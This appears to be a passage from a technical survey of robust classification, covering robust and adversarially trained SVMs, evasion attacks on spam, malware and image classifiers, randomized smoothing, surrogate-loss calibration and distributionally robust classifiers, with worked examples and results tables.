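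Training works as it does for interval data. Legitimate points keep their ordinary margin constraint, while each malicious point must have enough extra margin to cover the worst change. In the free-range model, the extra margin is C_f times a sum with one term for each feature:

- w_j(x_ij − min_j) if w_j is positive;
- |w_j|(max_j − x_ij) if w_j is negative.

In the restrained model, a feature adds to the sum only if moving it towards the target lowers the score. In both models the extra margin is a convex function of w. Zhou and colleagues used linear programming duality to replace it with linear constraints, so the SVM is still a convex quadratic program.

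They tested the classifiers on two artificial data sets and two real ones, one of 4,601 emails with 57 features and the other of 350,000 web pages with 254. To simulate an attack, they moved each malicious test point a fraction f of the way towards a randomly chosen legitimate one. The table shows accuracy for some of their settings. The free-range figures come from separate runs, in which the ordinary SVM's accuracy differed by up to about 2 percentage points.

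| Data and classifier | f = 0 | f = 0.3 | f = 0.5 | f = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email, ordinary SVM | 88.4% | 81.2% | 76.1% | 68.6% |
| Email, restrained, C_δ = 0.5 | 87.4% | 86.0% | 84.9% | 80.4% |
| Email, free-range, C_f = 0.5 | 87.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% | 80.4% |
| Web pages, ordinary SVM | 87.1% | 76.9% | 65.9% | 51.2% |
| Web pages, restrained, C_ξ = 0.5 | 85.5% | 83.3% | 77.2% | 64.1% |
| Web pages, free-range, C_f = 0.3 | 76.0% | 74.6% | 73.2% | 64.3% |

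On the emails, both models lost about 1 percentage point of accuracy without an attack and gained about 12 at f = 0.7. On the web pages, the free-range classifier lost 11 points without an attack, which supports Zhou and colleagues' view that this model is often too pessimistic. With C_f at 0.7 or more, its accuracy was 60.6% at every level of attack, almost certainly because it labelled every page as spam. Zhou and colleagues' claim that the restrained classifier loses nothing on the web pages without an attack is true only for the mildest settings. In the range they recommend, C_ξ of 0.5 or more, it lost between 1.6 and 4.9 points.

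The restrained model also has a flaw that matters for spam. If a message doesn't contain a certain word, x_ij is 0 and the ratio in the formula is 1 for any target other than 0. With C_δ = 1, the setting for the web pages, the opponent then can't add the word at all in the model, even though adding innocent words is the paper's example of how spammers avoid detection. The ratio is also 1 when a feature and its target have opposite signs, which may be why the restrained classifier stayed within a percentage point of the ordinary SVM on the second artificial data set, whatever the value of C_ξ.

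Zhou and colleagues deliberately made the simulated attacks different from the ones they trained against, but both move malicious points roughly toward the legitimate data. More importantly, the simulated attack ignores the classifier's weights, w, while the training assumes an opponent who knows them. The results therefore don't show how the classifiers would do against that opponent. The paper also reports only overall accuracy, which doesn't separate blocked legitimate mail from missed spam. A filter trained to catch spam that looks more like ordinary mail will tend to block more ordinary mail, and users may mind that more than the spam.

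### Ordinary SVMs against an informed opponent

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, studied an opponent who does use the classifier. Starting from a malicious example, the opponent looks for the change within a set distance that lowers the classifier's score the most. The method works for any classifier whose score has a gradient, whereas earlier work on evasion had covered only linear classifiers and a limited class of others.

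Biggio and colleagues' main test was detecting malicious PDF files, with 500 malicious and 500 legitimate files. The simulated opponent could add content to a file but not remove any, because removing it might break the file. The researchers set each classifier to flag 0.5% of legitimate files by mistake and measured how many malicious files it missed as the number of permitted changes grew.

A linear SVM missed almost all of them after 5 to 10 changes, whatever the value of C. In Xu and colleagues' terms, lowering C protects against a larger total error across the whole training set, but here the opponent has a separate budget for every file. The norms also differ. The opponent can make only a limited number of changes, so the damage per change depends on the largest weights the opponent can exploit, and a weight vector with a small Euclidean length can still have a few relatively large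 weights.

SVMs with a Gaussian kernel were somewhat harder to evade. Neural networks at first seemed much more robust, largely because their scores were nearly flat in places and gave the search no direction to follow. When Biggio and colleagues also steered the search towards inputs that resembled legitimate files, it succeeded more often against both the networks and the kernel SVMs.

Biggio and colleagues also simulated an opponent who didn't know the classifier's weights. This opponent trained a substitute on 100 examples labelled by the real classifier and used it to plan the changes, which worked almost as well as planning them with full knowledge of the classifier.

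They suggested defending against such attacks by adding them to the training data or by drawing the boundary more tightly around the legitimate examples, so that a malicious file would have to closely resemble a legitimate one to get through. They expected either defence to cause more false alarms.

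## Comparison with norm-bounded adversarial perturbations, 2013 to 2026

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that changes people could hardly see could make deep neural networks mislabel photographs. Most research on such attacks has since assumed that the opponent uses a norm-bounded adversarial perturbation, which is a change δ to an input, chosen to cause an error, whose length in a fixed norm is at most r. The radius r is the same for every input.

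### How the model became standard

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change, measured by Euclidean norm, that makes a classifier give an image a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel within its valid range. They could solve this problem only approximately for deep networks, but they found a change that worked for every image they tried. Many of the altered images also fooled networks trained on different data.

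Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, fixed the radius instead and looked for the most harmful change within it. They used the max norm, so no pixel could change by more than r. The allowed changes form a box, and the most harmful change to a linear score is at a corner, where each feature changes by r in a direction set by the sign of its weight. With n features whose weights have average size m, this changes the score by rmn, so many tiny changes to the features add up to a large change in the score. They trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Its error was 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% under attack with r = 0.25.

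For a neural network, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the weights with the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, calling this the fast gradient sign method. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, then stated a general training problem in which the parameters are chosen to minimize the largest loss within a set of allowed perturbations, averaged over the data. They traced the formulation back through robust optimization to the statistician Abraham Wald.

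### The adversarial hinge loss

For a linear SVM, this training problem has a familiar solution. The hinge loss max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)) never falls when the score y(w·x + b) falls, so the most harmful δ is the one that lowers the score most. Over all δ of length at most r, the largest drop is r times the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖_*. The worst loss is therefore

max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b) + r‖w‖_*).

This is the slack that a training point needs in a bounded-set SVM when every point's uncertainty set is a norm ball of the same radius r. Apart from any additional penalty on w, adversarial training of a linear SVM is therefore the same optimization problem as the bounded-error SVM of 2003 for the Euclidean norm, or the equal-box classifier of 2019 for the max norm. Xu and colleagues wrote the earlier robust SVMs as a minimum over classifiers of a maximum over perturbations years before Mądry and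 colleagues used that form for deep networks.

In the earlier example with w = (3, 4) and a box of half-width 0.1, a point with a score of 1.2 has an ordinary hinge loss of 0 but an adversarial hinge loss of 1 − 1.2 + 0.7 = 0.5.

The same argument works for any loss that never falls when the score falls. For logistic regression it gives

log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b) + r‖w‖_*)).

Goodfellow and colleagues derived this loss for the max norm. Their printed formula also multiplies ‖w‖₁ by the label, which would reward large weights on negative examples, but this is presumably a misprint. They noted that ordinary 1-norm regularization adds its penalty to the total cost, whereas the penalty here is inside the loss and fades as a point's score rises. They therefore considered regularization more pessimistic. In one of their networks, a 1-norm penalty with a coefficient of 0.0025 was too strong for training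 to succeed, while adversarial training worked well with r = 0.25.

This problem also differs from the regularized SVM because the penalty is inside the loss. *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (Bao, Scott and Sugiyama, 2020) credits Xu and colleagues with showing that an SVM with a Euclidean ball around every input is equivalent to the ordinary regularized SVM. But the proof by Xu and colleagues requires all the points to share one budget instead of each having a separate ball.

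### Different sets, different data

Although the formulas agree, the radius has a different source. In the 2003 interval model, each data entry had its own standard error. Goodfellow and colleagues started from a similar idea, that a classifier shouldn't respond to changes smaller than the sensor's precision, which for many digital images is 1/255 of the brightness range. But their radius of 0.25 for handwritten digits is about 64 times as large, which they justified on the grounds that people can still read the altered digits. Mądry and colleagues also wanted the allowed changes to reflect which images look alike to people, and considered better measures of similarity than the max norm an important research direction.

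A single radius suits pixels, which all have the same scale, better than a table of blood pressures and cell counts. *Raw-Curve Quantum Fingerprints* (2026), which identifies quantum devices from their measurements, lets a max-norm attack change each feature by up to r times its standard deviation in the training set. This gives a box with unequal sides, like those of 2002. But the standard deviation measures how much a feature varies in the data, and a feature that varies a lot may still be easy to measure accurately. For Euclidean attacks, the paper multiplies r by the length of the vector of standard deviations, so the set is still a sphere.

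The perturbations also affect different data. Most of the robust SVMs allow for errors in the recorded training points. In the adversarial model, the training points are correct and the opponent changes inputs that arrive later. Adversarial training perturbs the training points only to simulate those changes. If the adversarial training loss is zero, the training points are therefore safe, but the proportion of new inputs that are safe must be inferred statistically.

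Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, divide the error under attack into the ordinary error and a boundary error, which is the share of inputs classified correctly before the attack but incorrectly after it. For a linear classifier and perturbations bounded by a Euclidean radius, the boundary error can be small even in high dimensions. Lange and Vasilyan (2025), in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, note that for a broad family of distributions the share of inputs within r of a linear boundary is proportional to r. If every feature is an independent Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and the boundary passes through the mean, about 8% of inputs are within 0.1 of it, regardless of the number of features.

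With a max-norm radius of 0.1, by contrast, an opponent can change every feature by 0.1. If the 784 weights are equal, this can move a point 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 towards the boundary, and 99.5% of the inputs lie within that distance of it.

Lange and Vasilyan also show that the usual efficient method for learning a linear boundary from noisy labels can lose this advantage. The method fits a polynomial, whose curved boundary may pass close to a constant fraction of the inputs even when r is small. They add steps that reduce this fraction to roughly the order of r while keeping the method's total computing time about the same.

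If an attack pushes an input across the true boundary, the input's correct label changes, so the classifier should change its answer too. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) therefore studies attacks that fool a linear classifier without changing the true label. No such attack exists against a classifier that has learned the true boundary exactly, but its boundary error is still positive because some inputs lie close to that boundary. Measurement error doesn't raise the problem of changing labels, because the label belongs to the true object and not to the faulty reading.

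### Networks without a formula for the worst case

Deep networks, like most kernel classifiers, have no general formula for the largest loss in a ball. Mądry and colleagues searched for it with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes small steps to increase the loss and returns to the allowed set whenever a step leaves it. They ran the search from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and it ended at many different places with very similar losses. They concluded that training against this attack should protect a network against any attack that uses only gradients. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks kept an accuracy of more than 89% on handwritten digits and 46% on the CIFAR-10 photographs.

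This search gives only a lower bound on the worst loss. A robust SVM uses the exact worst loss over its uncertainty sets, and the feature-space balls for kernels give an upper bound, so either can prove that a training point is safe. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that isolated points with a much larger loss might exist, but their experiments suggested that gradient methods would have trouble finding them.

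Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear classifiers. If so, the linear formulas would also describe attacks on networks fairly well. Many networks are piecewise linear, and the argument requires an image and its attacked version to lie in the same linear piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that in practice they lay in different pieces, and that the network was more nonlinear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The fast gradient sign method still often works, but its success does not show that a network is linear all the way from the image to its attacked version.

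### The gap between noise and attack

Chance constraints give much less protection against an adversary than the size of the noise suggests. If an input has 784 features, like a small image of a digit, and each feature has independent noise with standard deviation 0.1, the noise vector typically has length 0.1 × √784 = 2.8.

A linear classifier is right with probability 95% if the point's mean position is κ × 0.1 from the boundary. With the multipliers of Shivaswamy and colleagues, that distance is 0.16 for Gaussian noise and 0.44 for any distribution with the same mean and covariance. If the mean position is exactly this far away, an adversary can always cause an error by moving the point slightly farther than this distance, straight towards the boundary. This move is about 17 times shorter than the typical noise in the Gaussian case and about 6 times shorter in the distribution-free case.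 With equal weights, a distance of 0.16 means changing each pixel by 0.006, or about 1.5 of 255 brightness levels.

The ratio of the two lengths is √n/κ, so it grows with the number of features.

Szegedy and colleagues measured the gap on handwritten digits with three linear classifiers that differed only in regularization strength. The table shows their per-pixel distortions converted to Euclidean lengths.

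| Regularization strength | Ordinary test error | Error with random noise of length 2.8 | Average length of the chosen changes that fool it on every image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 7.4% | 5.0% | 1.7 |
| 0.01 | 9.4% | 10.1% | 2.8 |
| 1 | 20% | 18.3% | 3.9 |

For the middle classifier, the noise and the attacks had the same length. The classifier already had a 10% error on the unmodified training images, so the noise did almost no harm, while the attacks always succeeded. Stronger regularization more than doubled the length an attack needs, as expected from the link between regularization and robustness, but it also nearly tripled the error on unmodified images.

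These images were much farther from the boundary than the chance constraint requires. A distance of 1.7 is 17 standard deviations of the noise, so the noise made little difference. Good results on noisy data are therefore weak evidence of robustness to attacks, even when the noise is much larger than the attack.

Training on random noise also gives little protection against adversarial perturbations. If each of n features changes by r in a random direction, a score with weights of equal size m typically changes by rm√n. An attack that chooses each direction to move the score the same way changes it by rmn, which is 28 times as much for 784 features. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on images with random changes of ±r in every pixel. It misclassified 86.2% of test images perturbed by the fast gradient sign method, compared with 89.4% for a network with ordinary training and 17.9%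 for one trained on adversarial examples.

### Randomized smoothing

Noise can nevertheless certify that an attack will fail. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier, such as a deep network. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature of an input, many times over, and predict the label that the classifier gives most often. With two classes, if a share p of the noisy copies get the winning label, no change shorter than

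σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the prediction of this smoothed classifier.

To prove this, fix a change δ and consider all the classifiers that give the winning label to a share p of the noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues show that δ does the most damage to a linear one whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. For that classifier the input is σΦ⁻¹(p) from the boundary, so after the change the winning label's share is

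Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), and every other classifier with the same p does at least as well.

The formula relates probability to distance in the same way as the Gaussian chance constraint. The constraint fixes the probability 1 − ε and requires the input to be at least σΦ⁻¹(1 − ε) from the boundary, whereas smoothing measures the probability p and uses it to calculate the distance. With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.95, that distance is again 0.16. If the original classifier is linear, smoothing doesn't change its predictions, and the certified radius is the exact distance to the boundary. For other classifiers, the guarantee applies only to the smoothed version.

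Cohen and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The noise lengths in the table assume images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels, and the required shares follow from the formula.

| Certified radius | σ | Typical length of the noise | Share of noisy copies required | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
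| 0.5 | 0.25 | 97 | 97.7% | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 194 | 97.7% | 37% | 57% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 194 | 99.997% | 19% | 57% |
| 3 | 1 | 388 | 99.87% | 12% | 44% |

Noise of length 97 thus certifies a radius of 0.5. An opponent limited to a radius of 1 could change one pixel value from black to full brightness, or 1,000 pixel values by 8 levels each. At the time, no other method could certify networks of this size. For a network, p has to be estimated from random samples, so each certificate holds only with high probability, and every prediction takes many runs of the network.

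If the noise has the same standard deviation in every feature, the certified region is a sphere. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes work on other shapes. Certifying an ellipsoid requires only a change of coordinates. With Gaussian noise of covariance Σ, the certified region contains every change δ for which Σ^(−1/2)δ has Euclidean norm less than Φ⁻¹(p). This region is the ellipsoid of the Gaussian chance constraint, with κ = Φ⁻¹(p).

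### The minimax probability machine under attack

The minimax probability machine (MPM) bounds the error on new points, so it is easy to work out what an attack does to its guarantee. Suppose an opponent can move every point by up to r in Euclidean length. A positive point is now at risk whenever w·x + b is at most r‖w‖, instead of only when it is at most 0. This brings the boundary closer to the class mean by

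r‖w‖/√(wᵀΣw)

standard deviations. The worst-case error is 1/(1 + d²), where d is what remains of the original distance κ.

In the example with class means 4 apart and a standard deviation of 1, the original κ is 2. A perturbation radius of 1 reduces κ to 1 and raises the bound from 20% to 50%. In the worst distribution, half the class lies one standard deviation from the mean toward the boundary, and the opponent pushes all of it across.

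| Radius r | Distance left, in standard deviations | Worst-case error | Error for Gaussian classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 20% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 30.8% | 6.7% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 15.9% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 80% | 30.9% |
| 2 | 0 | 100% | 50% |

The figures are the same for the 20 features of Twonorm, where points typically lie 4.5 from their class mean. A chosen shift of less than a quarter of that distance can therefore make the guarantee worthless.

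One can also train the MPM for such an attack. If the opponent can move both classes, the largest κ for a given w is

κ = (w·(μ₊ − μ₋) − 2r‖w‖)/(s₊ + s₋),

where s₊ and s₋ are again the standard deviations of w·x in the two classes. For a fixed κ this is a cone constraint, so a search over κ finds the best classifier. The best direction may change. Suppose the classifier can use only one of two features. The means are 4 apart in one feature, where each class has a standard deviation of 0.5, and 8 apart in the other, where it is 1.25. Without an attack, the feature with less spread is better, because its κ is 4 and not 3.2. With r = 1, the values are 2 and 2.4, so the feature with the wider separation is better.

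If the opponent can instead move each point by up to ν standard deviations of its class in any direction, the attack has the same effect as Lanckriet and colleagues' correction for errors in the estimated means, and the hyperplane doesn't move. This is because the perturbation that most harms a linear classifier is the same for every point in a class, so the attack shifts the class mean.

### Where convex losses fail

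The hinge loss is a convex substitute for the number of errors. For ordinary classification it is calibrated, meaning that at any given input, scores that bring the average hinge loss close to its minimum also bring the probability of error close to its minimum. Bao and colleagues proved that no convex loss is calibrated for linear classifiers when an error means that some perturbation of length at most r can cause a mistake. Their published version used a wrong definition of calibration, but the result still holds under the corrected definition.

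With ‖w‖ fixed at 1, the score equals the signed distance to the boundary. When an input's two labels are equally likely, the classifier is wrong half the time if the input is more than r from the boundary, but the opponent can always cause an error if it is closer. A good loss must therefore have a higher average over the two labels near the boundary than away from it. But for a convex loss, this average is convex and symmetric in the score, so it has a minimum at zero, on the boundary. The table shows this for r = 0.1.

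| Score | Error under attack | Hinge loss | Logistic loss | Sigmoid loss shifted by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 0.693 | 0.622 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1 | 0.724 | 0.616 |
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 0.813 | 0.598 |

The logistic loss is lowest in the worst position, and the hinge loss is equally low in all three. The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^(score − 0.5)), is lowest far from the boundary. It is calibrated but not convex, so training can stop at a suboptimal solution.

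With ‖w‖ = 1, the adversarial hinge loss for Euclidean balls is a hinge loss shifted by r, so the result covers it too. However, the problem arises only at inputs whose labels are close to evenly split. If the probability of the more likely label always exceeds one half by some fixed amount, however small, the hinge loss is calibrated. For r = 0.1, the logistic loss is calibrated only if that probability is always above about 52.5%.

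Bao and colleagues also compared the losses on pairs of handwritten digits, with attacks of radius 0.1. The average error under attack across the nine pairs in their main table was 10.3% for the ramp loss, a piecewise linear relative of the sigmoid, 11.4% for the hinge loss, 13.0% for the sigmoid loss and 28.6% for the logistic loss. They concluded that the nonconvex losses do better, but the table only weakly supports the theory, since the hinge loss beat the calibrated sigmoid loss on seven of the nine pairs. The ramp loss was used with a shift of 0.5, but their corrected condition requires a shift between 0.9 and 1.1.

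The artificial examples fit the theory better. In one example with many wrong labels near the boundary, 10.4% of points were within reach of an attack under the hinge loss, compared with 1.2% under the ramp loss.

Calibration concerns one input at a time, so minimizing a calibrated loss may still produce the wrong classifier. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021) gives guarantees when some classifier in the class makes no errors under attack, and finds that many common losses have no guarantee otherwise. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) extends the negative result to losses that take the worst case over the perturbation ball, such as the adversarial hinge loss. For linear classifiers and neural networks, a convex loss of this kind gives no useful bound on the error under attack.

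Results are better for classifiers that can take any shape. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) shows that a loss works for every distribution exactly when, if the two labels are equally likely, some score has a lower average loss than a score of zero. Convex losses never meet this condition, but Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, calls the standard counterexample atypical. In that example, both classes have the same uniform distribution over a ball of radius r. A classifier that gives a tiny positive score everywhere except at the centre, where the score is slightly negative, has almost the lowest possible convex loss. But the opponent can make every prediction wrong by moving inputs to the centre or away from it, whereas giving all inputs the same label would be wrong only half the time.

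For data with a probability density, minimizing a convex loss under attack also minimizes the classification error under attack if and only if the best classifier under attack is unique, apart from differences that don't affect the error. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) examines this condition, and Frank adds bounds on how quickly the error under attack approaches its minimum as the loss does. The hard cases for robust SVMs are therefore classes that overlap heavily near the boundary, where the soft margin also has to allow the most violations.

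### Adversarially trained linear models since 2024

Ribeiro and colleagues noted in 2025 that researchers had studied adversarial training of linear models extensively over the previous five years. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a simple formula for the best classifier under attack when the classes are Gaussian with means μ and −μ and a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. If the classes are equally common, an attack does not change the best classifier. Otherwise, it has the same effect as shortening μ by r, which moves the boundary towards the rarer class. Once r reaches the length of μ, which is half the distance between the means, the best classifier always predicts the more common class. A bounded-set SVM with equally many points in each class returns w = 0 at the same threshold.

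For example, suppose the means are 4 apart and 20% of cases are positive. The best boundary is 0.35 from the midpoint without an attack and 0.69 with r = 1. On unaltered inputs, this shift lowers the accuracy for positive cases from 95.1% to 90.4% and raises it slightly for negative ones. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) derives similar shifts for subgroups. Protection against an attack can therefore reduce accuracy more for one group than for another, even when no attack takes place.

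The 2025 thesis also considers a requirement between random noise and the worst case. The perturbation is uniform over the ball, and the classifier must be right with a stated probability. With 784 features, r = 1 and a probability of 95%, the noise moves a point more than 0.06 towards the boundary only 5% of the time. The best boundary is then 0.36 from the midpoint, almost where it would be without perturbation.

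Vilucchio and colleagues return to ellipsoids, using a matrix to let attacks change some features more than others. They calculate the exact errors of linear classifiers in the limit where the numbers of features and examples grow in proportion, assuming Gaussian inputs and labels that come from a linear rule with noise. They find that the penalty on w should use the dual norm of the attack, such as the 1-norm for a max-norm attack, and that this choice matters more as attacks get stronger and data scarcer. The 2003 bounded-error SVM doesn't follow this rule, because it combines spheres with a 1-norm penalty. Their ellipsoid has the same shape for every input, as in El Ghaoui's 2002 version, so the method still can't treat one patient's measurements as less reliable than another's.

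*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) studies logistic regression trained by gradient descent against max-norm attacks, which can move each point anywhere within a box around it. If some hyperplane through the origin separates the classes even under attack, then with any constant step size the direction of w converges to the one that separates the boxes with the widest margin. This is the direction given by the hard-margin SVM with a box around each point and no offset.

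In one example, two positive points are at (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), and the adversary can change each coordinate by up to 0.25. The ordinary SVM direction is (0.89, 0.45). The robust direction is (1, 0), because the adversary can reduce the second coordinate of the first point to zero. Gradient descent approaches the robust direction slowly, with a remaining error of about log(log t)/log t after t steps, or 0.19 after a million steps. A solver for the equivalent SVM would typically need a few dozen iterations.

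Feng and Paudice also prove that no step size works well on every data set. For any number of steps T above a modest minimum, they construct a single training point on which the adversarial loss stays above a fixed level for all step sizes. The point has one large coordinate and 16T⁴ tiny ones, which is 1.6 billion for T = 100. The weights of the tiny coordinates keep switching sign, and together they cancel the progress on the large one. Such data is unlikely to occur in practice, and the robust SVM for it is trivial, with all the weight on the large coordinate.

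## Distributionally robust classifiers, 2015 to 2026

A distributionally robust classifier minimizes the worst error or loss over a set of probability distributions, called an ambiguity set. The minimax probability machine (MPM) and the Chebyshev constraints already did this for the set of all distributions with a given mean and covariance. Since about 2015, researchers have also used sets that allow for uncertainty in the moments and sets of all distributions close to the training data.

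### Uncertain moments

Wang, Fan and Pardalos (2018), in *Robust chance-constrained support vector machines with second-order moment information*, revisited the SVM with one chance constraint per training point. When the moments are known, their second-order cone program (SOCP) is the one Shivaswamy and colleagues derived in 2006. They also derived a semidefinite program with the same solution.

The semidefinite program comes from a more general proof of the Chebyshev bound. If a quadratic function is never negative and is at least 1 wherever the point violates its margin constraint, then the function's mean is at least the probability of a violation. This mean depends only on the point's mean and covariance, so it bounds the probability for every distribution with those moments, and the smallest such bound is exact. For a linear boundary, the best function is a scaled version of the (T +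 c)² in the proof for the MPM, so the general method gives no better bound. It is more useful for curved boundaries. In *A distributionally robust chance-constrained kernel-free quadratic surface support vector machine* (2024), Lin, Fang and colleagues derived both a semidefinite program and an SOCP for a boundary that is a quadratic surface.

Pardalos (2016), in *Robust Machine Learning Optimization Models with Data Uncertainties*, compared the two programs for linear boundaries. The breast cancer data cover 683 patients with 9 features each, and the Ionosphere data cover 351 radar readings with 34 features each. The table shows the results for ε = 0.05. The slides give no unit for the times.

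| Data set | Share used for training | Test accuracy | Time, semidefinite | Time, SOCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 20% | 96.4% | 26.5 | 1.2 |
| Breast cancer | 80% | 97.1% | 141.8 | 4.1 |
| Ionosphere | 20% | 84.4% | 18.3 | 1.1 |
| Ionosphere | 80% | 87.8% | 97.9 | 3.0 |

The semidefinite program took 17 to 35 times as long. The failure probability ε hardly affected accuracy. Lowering it from 0.2 to 0.01 makes the ellipsoids five times as large, but changed accuracy on the breast cancer data by less than 1 percentage point.

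Wang and colleagues also allowed for errors in the estimated moments, much as the 2002 correction for the MPM did, but separately for each point. When a point's mean is estimated from repeated measurements, the true mean lies within ν standard deviations of the estimate with a chosen confidence, and the correction adds ν to the multiplier κ. With 50 measurements and 95% confidence, ν is about 0.7 for 9 features and 2.1 for 34. At ε = 0.05, this raises the multiplier from 4.36 to about 5.0 and 6.5, respectively.

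In Pardalos's experiments, each point had 50 simulated measurements with a hundredth of the training data's covariance. The breast cancer error was 4.2% without a correction, 4.1% with this correction, 4.0% with the one that lets each mean lie anywhere in a box, and 3.7% with the one for uncertain covariance. These differences are smaller than the variation between runs, which was about 1 percentage point. On Ionosphere, both corrections for the mean raised the error from 15.2% to 15.6%, and the correction for the covariance raised it to 19.2%. The experiments measured error on ordinary data, not on data altered by an attacker.

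Fan, Pardalos and Wang (2017) found interior-point solvers too slow for large data sets, so they studied stochastic subgradient descent, which needs only a small part of the data for each update. In *Anomaly Detection Under Uncertainty Using Distributionally Robust Optimization Approach*, Noormohammadi, MirHassani and Hooshmand Khaligh (2023) added a distributionally robust chance constraint to a one-class SVM, which learns from normal examples alone and flags data that don't resemble them.

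Faccini, Maggioni and Potra (2022) compared robust SVMs, which allow each data point to vary within a box or ellipsoid, with a distributionally robust SVM that limits average deviations along the principal directions of the data. All the models are convex. The robust SVMs helped most when there were few observations, while the distributionally robust one did better on larger data sets.

### All points at once

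Constraining each point separately only loosely limits the probability that all the constraints hold together. Suppose there are 100 training points, none needs slack, and each violates its margin constraint with probability 5%. If the errors of different points are independent, the probability that all 100 constraints hold is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If the errors are dependent, it can be anything from 0, when exactly five points fail every time, to 95%, when all the points fail whenever one does.

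A joint chance constraint requires all the margin constraints to hold at once with probability 1 − ε. A simple way to guarantee this is to divide ε equally among the 100 points, allowing each a failure probability of 0.0005. The table shows the effect on κ. In the Bernstein row, κ multiplies the half-widths of the errors' ranges instead of the errors' standard deviations, so that row's values are not comparable with the others.

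| What is known about the errors | κ for 5% at each point | κ for 5% over all 100 points |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.64 | 3.29 |
| Range and mean, independent features | 2.45 | 3.90 |
| Mean and covariance only | 4.36 | 44.7 |

The Chebyshev ellipsoids become ten times as large, which would reduce w to zero on most data. Knowing that the points are independent barely helps, because κ would still be 44.1. Sharper bounds for independent features, such as the one that *Tight Bound for Sum of Heterogeneous Random Variables* (2022) applies to the SVM, matter most at such small failure probabilities.

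Khanjani-Shiraz and colleagues (2023) derived an SOCP for an SVM with joint constraints. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), a review, describes how Nemirovski and Shapiro's Bernstein approximation extends to joint constraints. The extension requires independent random components, convex constraint functions and a convex set of distributions.

Classification rarely needs a joint guarantee. With separate constraints at ε = 0.05, the expected number of violations among 100 points is at most five, regardless of how the errors depend on each other. This expected number is closer to what an error rate measures than the probability of no violations, which a joint constraint controls. A joint constraint is more useful when a shared cause, such as a faulty instrument, could affect every point at once.

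### The cost of moving probability

Different distributions can have the same moments, so the gap between the MPM's guaranteed and actual error would remain even with unlimited data. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2017) instead uses a set of distributions that is centred on the training data and can shrink as the data accumulate.

They measured how far apart two distributions are by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest cost of turning one into the other by moving probability. Moving an amount of probability costs that amount times the distance it travels. If each of 100 training points carries 1% of the probability, moving one point by 3 costs 0.03, and so does moving every point by 0.03. A Wasserstein ball of radius ρ contains every distribution within distance ρ of the training data. (This ρ has nothing to do with the bound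 on covariance errors in the MPM.)

Suppose features can take any value and labels cannot change. For a linear classifier, the worst average hinge loss over the ball is

(1/N) Σ max(0, 1 − y_i(w·x_i + b)) + ρ‖w‖_*,

where ‖w‖_* is the dual norm of w.

The loss rises by at most ‖w‖_* times the distance moved, as in the proof by Xu and colleagues. The average distance is at most ρ, so the average loss rises by at most ρ‖w‖_*.

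To see that the loss can come arbitrarily close to this value, take a small share γ of one point's probability and move it by ρN/γ in the most harmful direction. This uses the entire budget, since (γ/N) × (ρN/γ) = ρ. The score of the moved share falls by (ρN/γ)‖w‖_*. If the point's original score was s, the average loss rises by at least

ρ‖w‖_* − (γ/N) max(0, s − 1).

The last term disappears as γ shrinks to zero.

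This is again the objective of a regularized SVM. It matches Xu and colleagues' formula for a shared budget c if c = Nρ. For separable data, their formula can overestimate the worst-case loss under a shared budget, because each point must move as a whole. A Wasserstein ball also includes distributions that split a point's probability mass. In the earlier example with points at 1 and −1 and w = 2, a ball with ρ = 0.75 allows total losses arbitrarily close to the 3 given by the formula, while the equivalent shared budget allows only 2. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues note that no efficient algorithm is known for the shared-budget problem when the formula fails, whereas the Wasserstein problem can always be solved efficiently.

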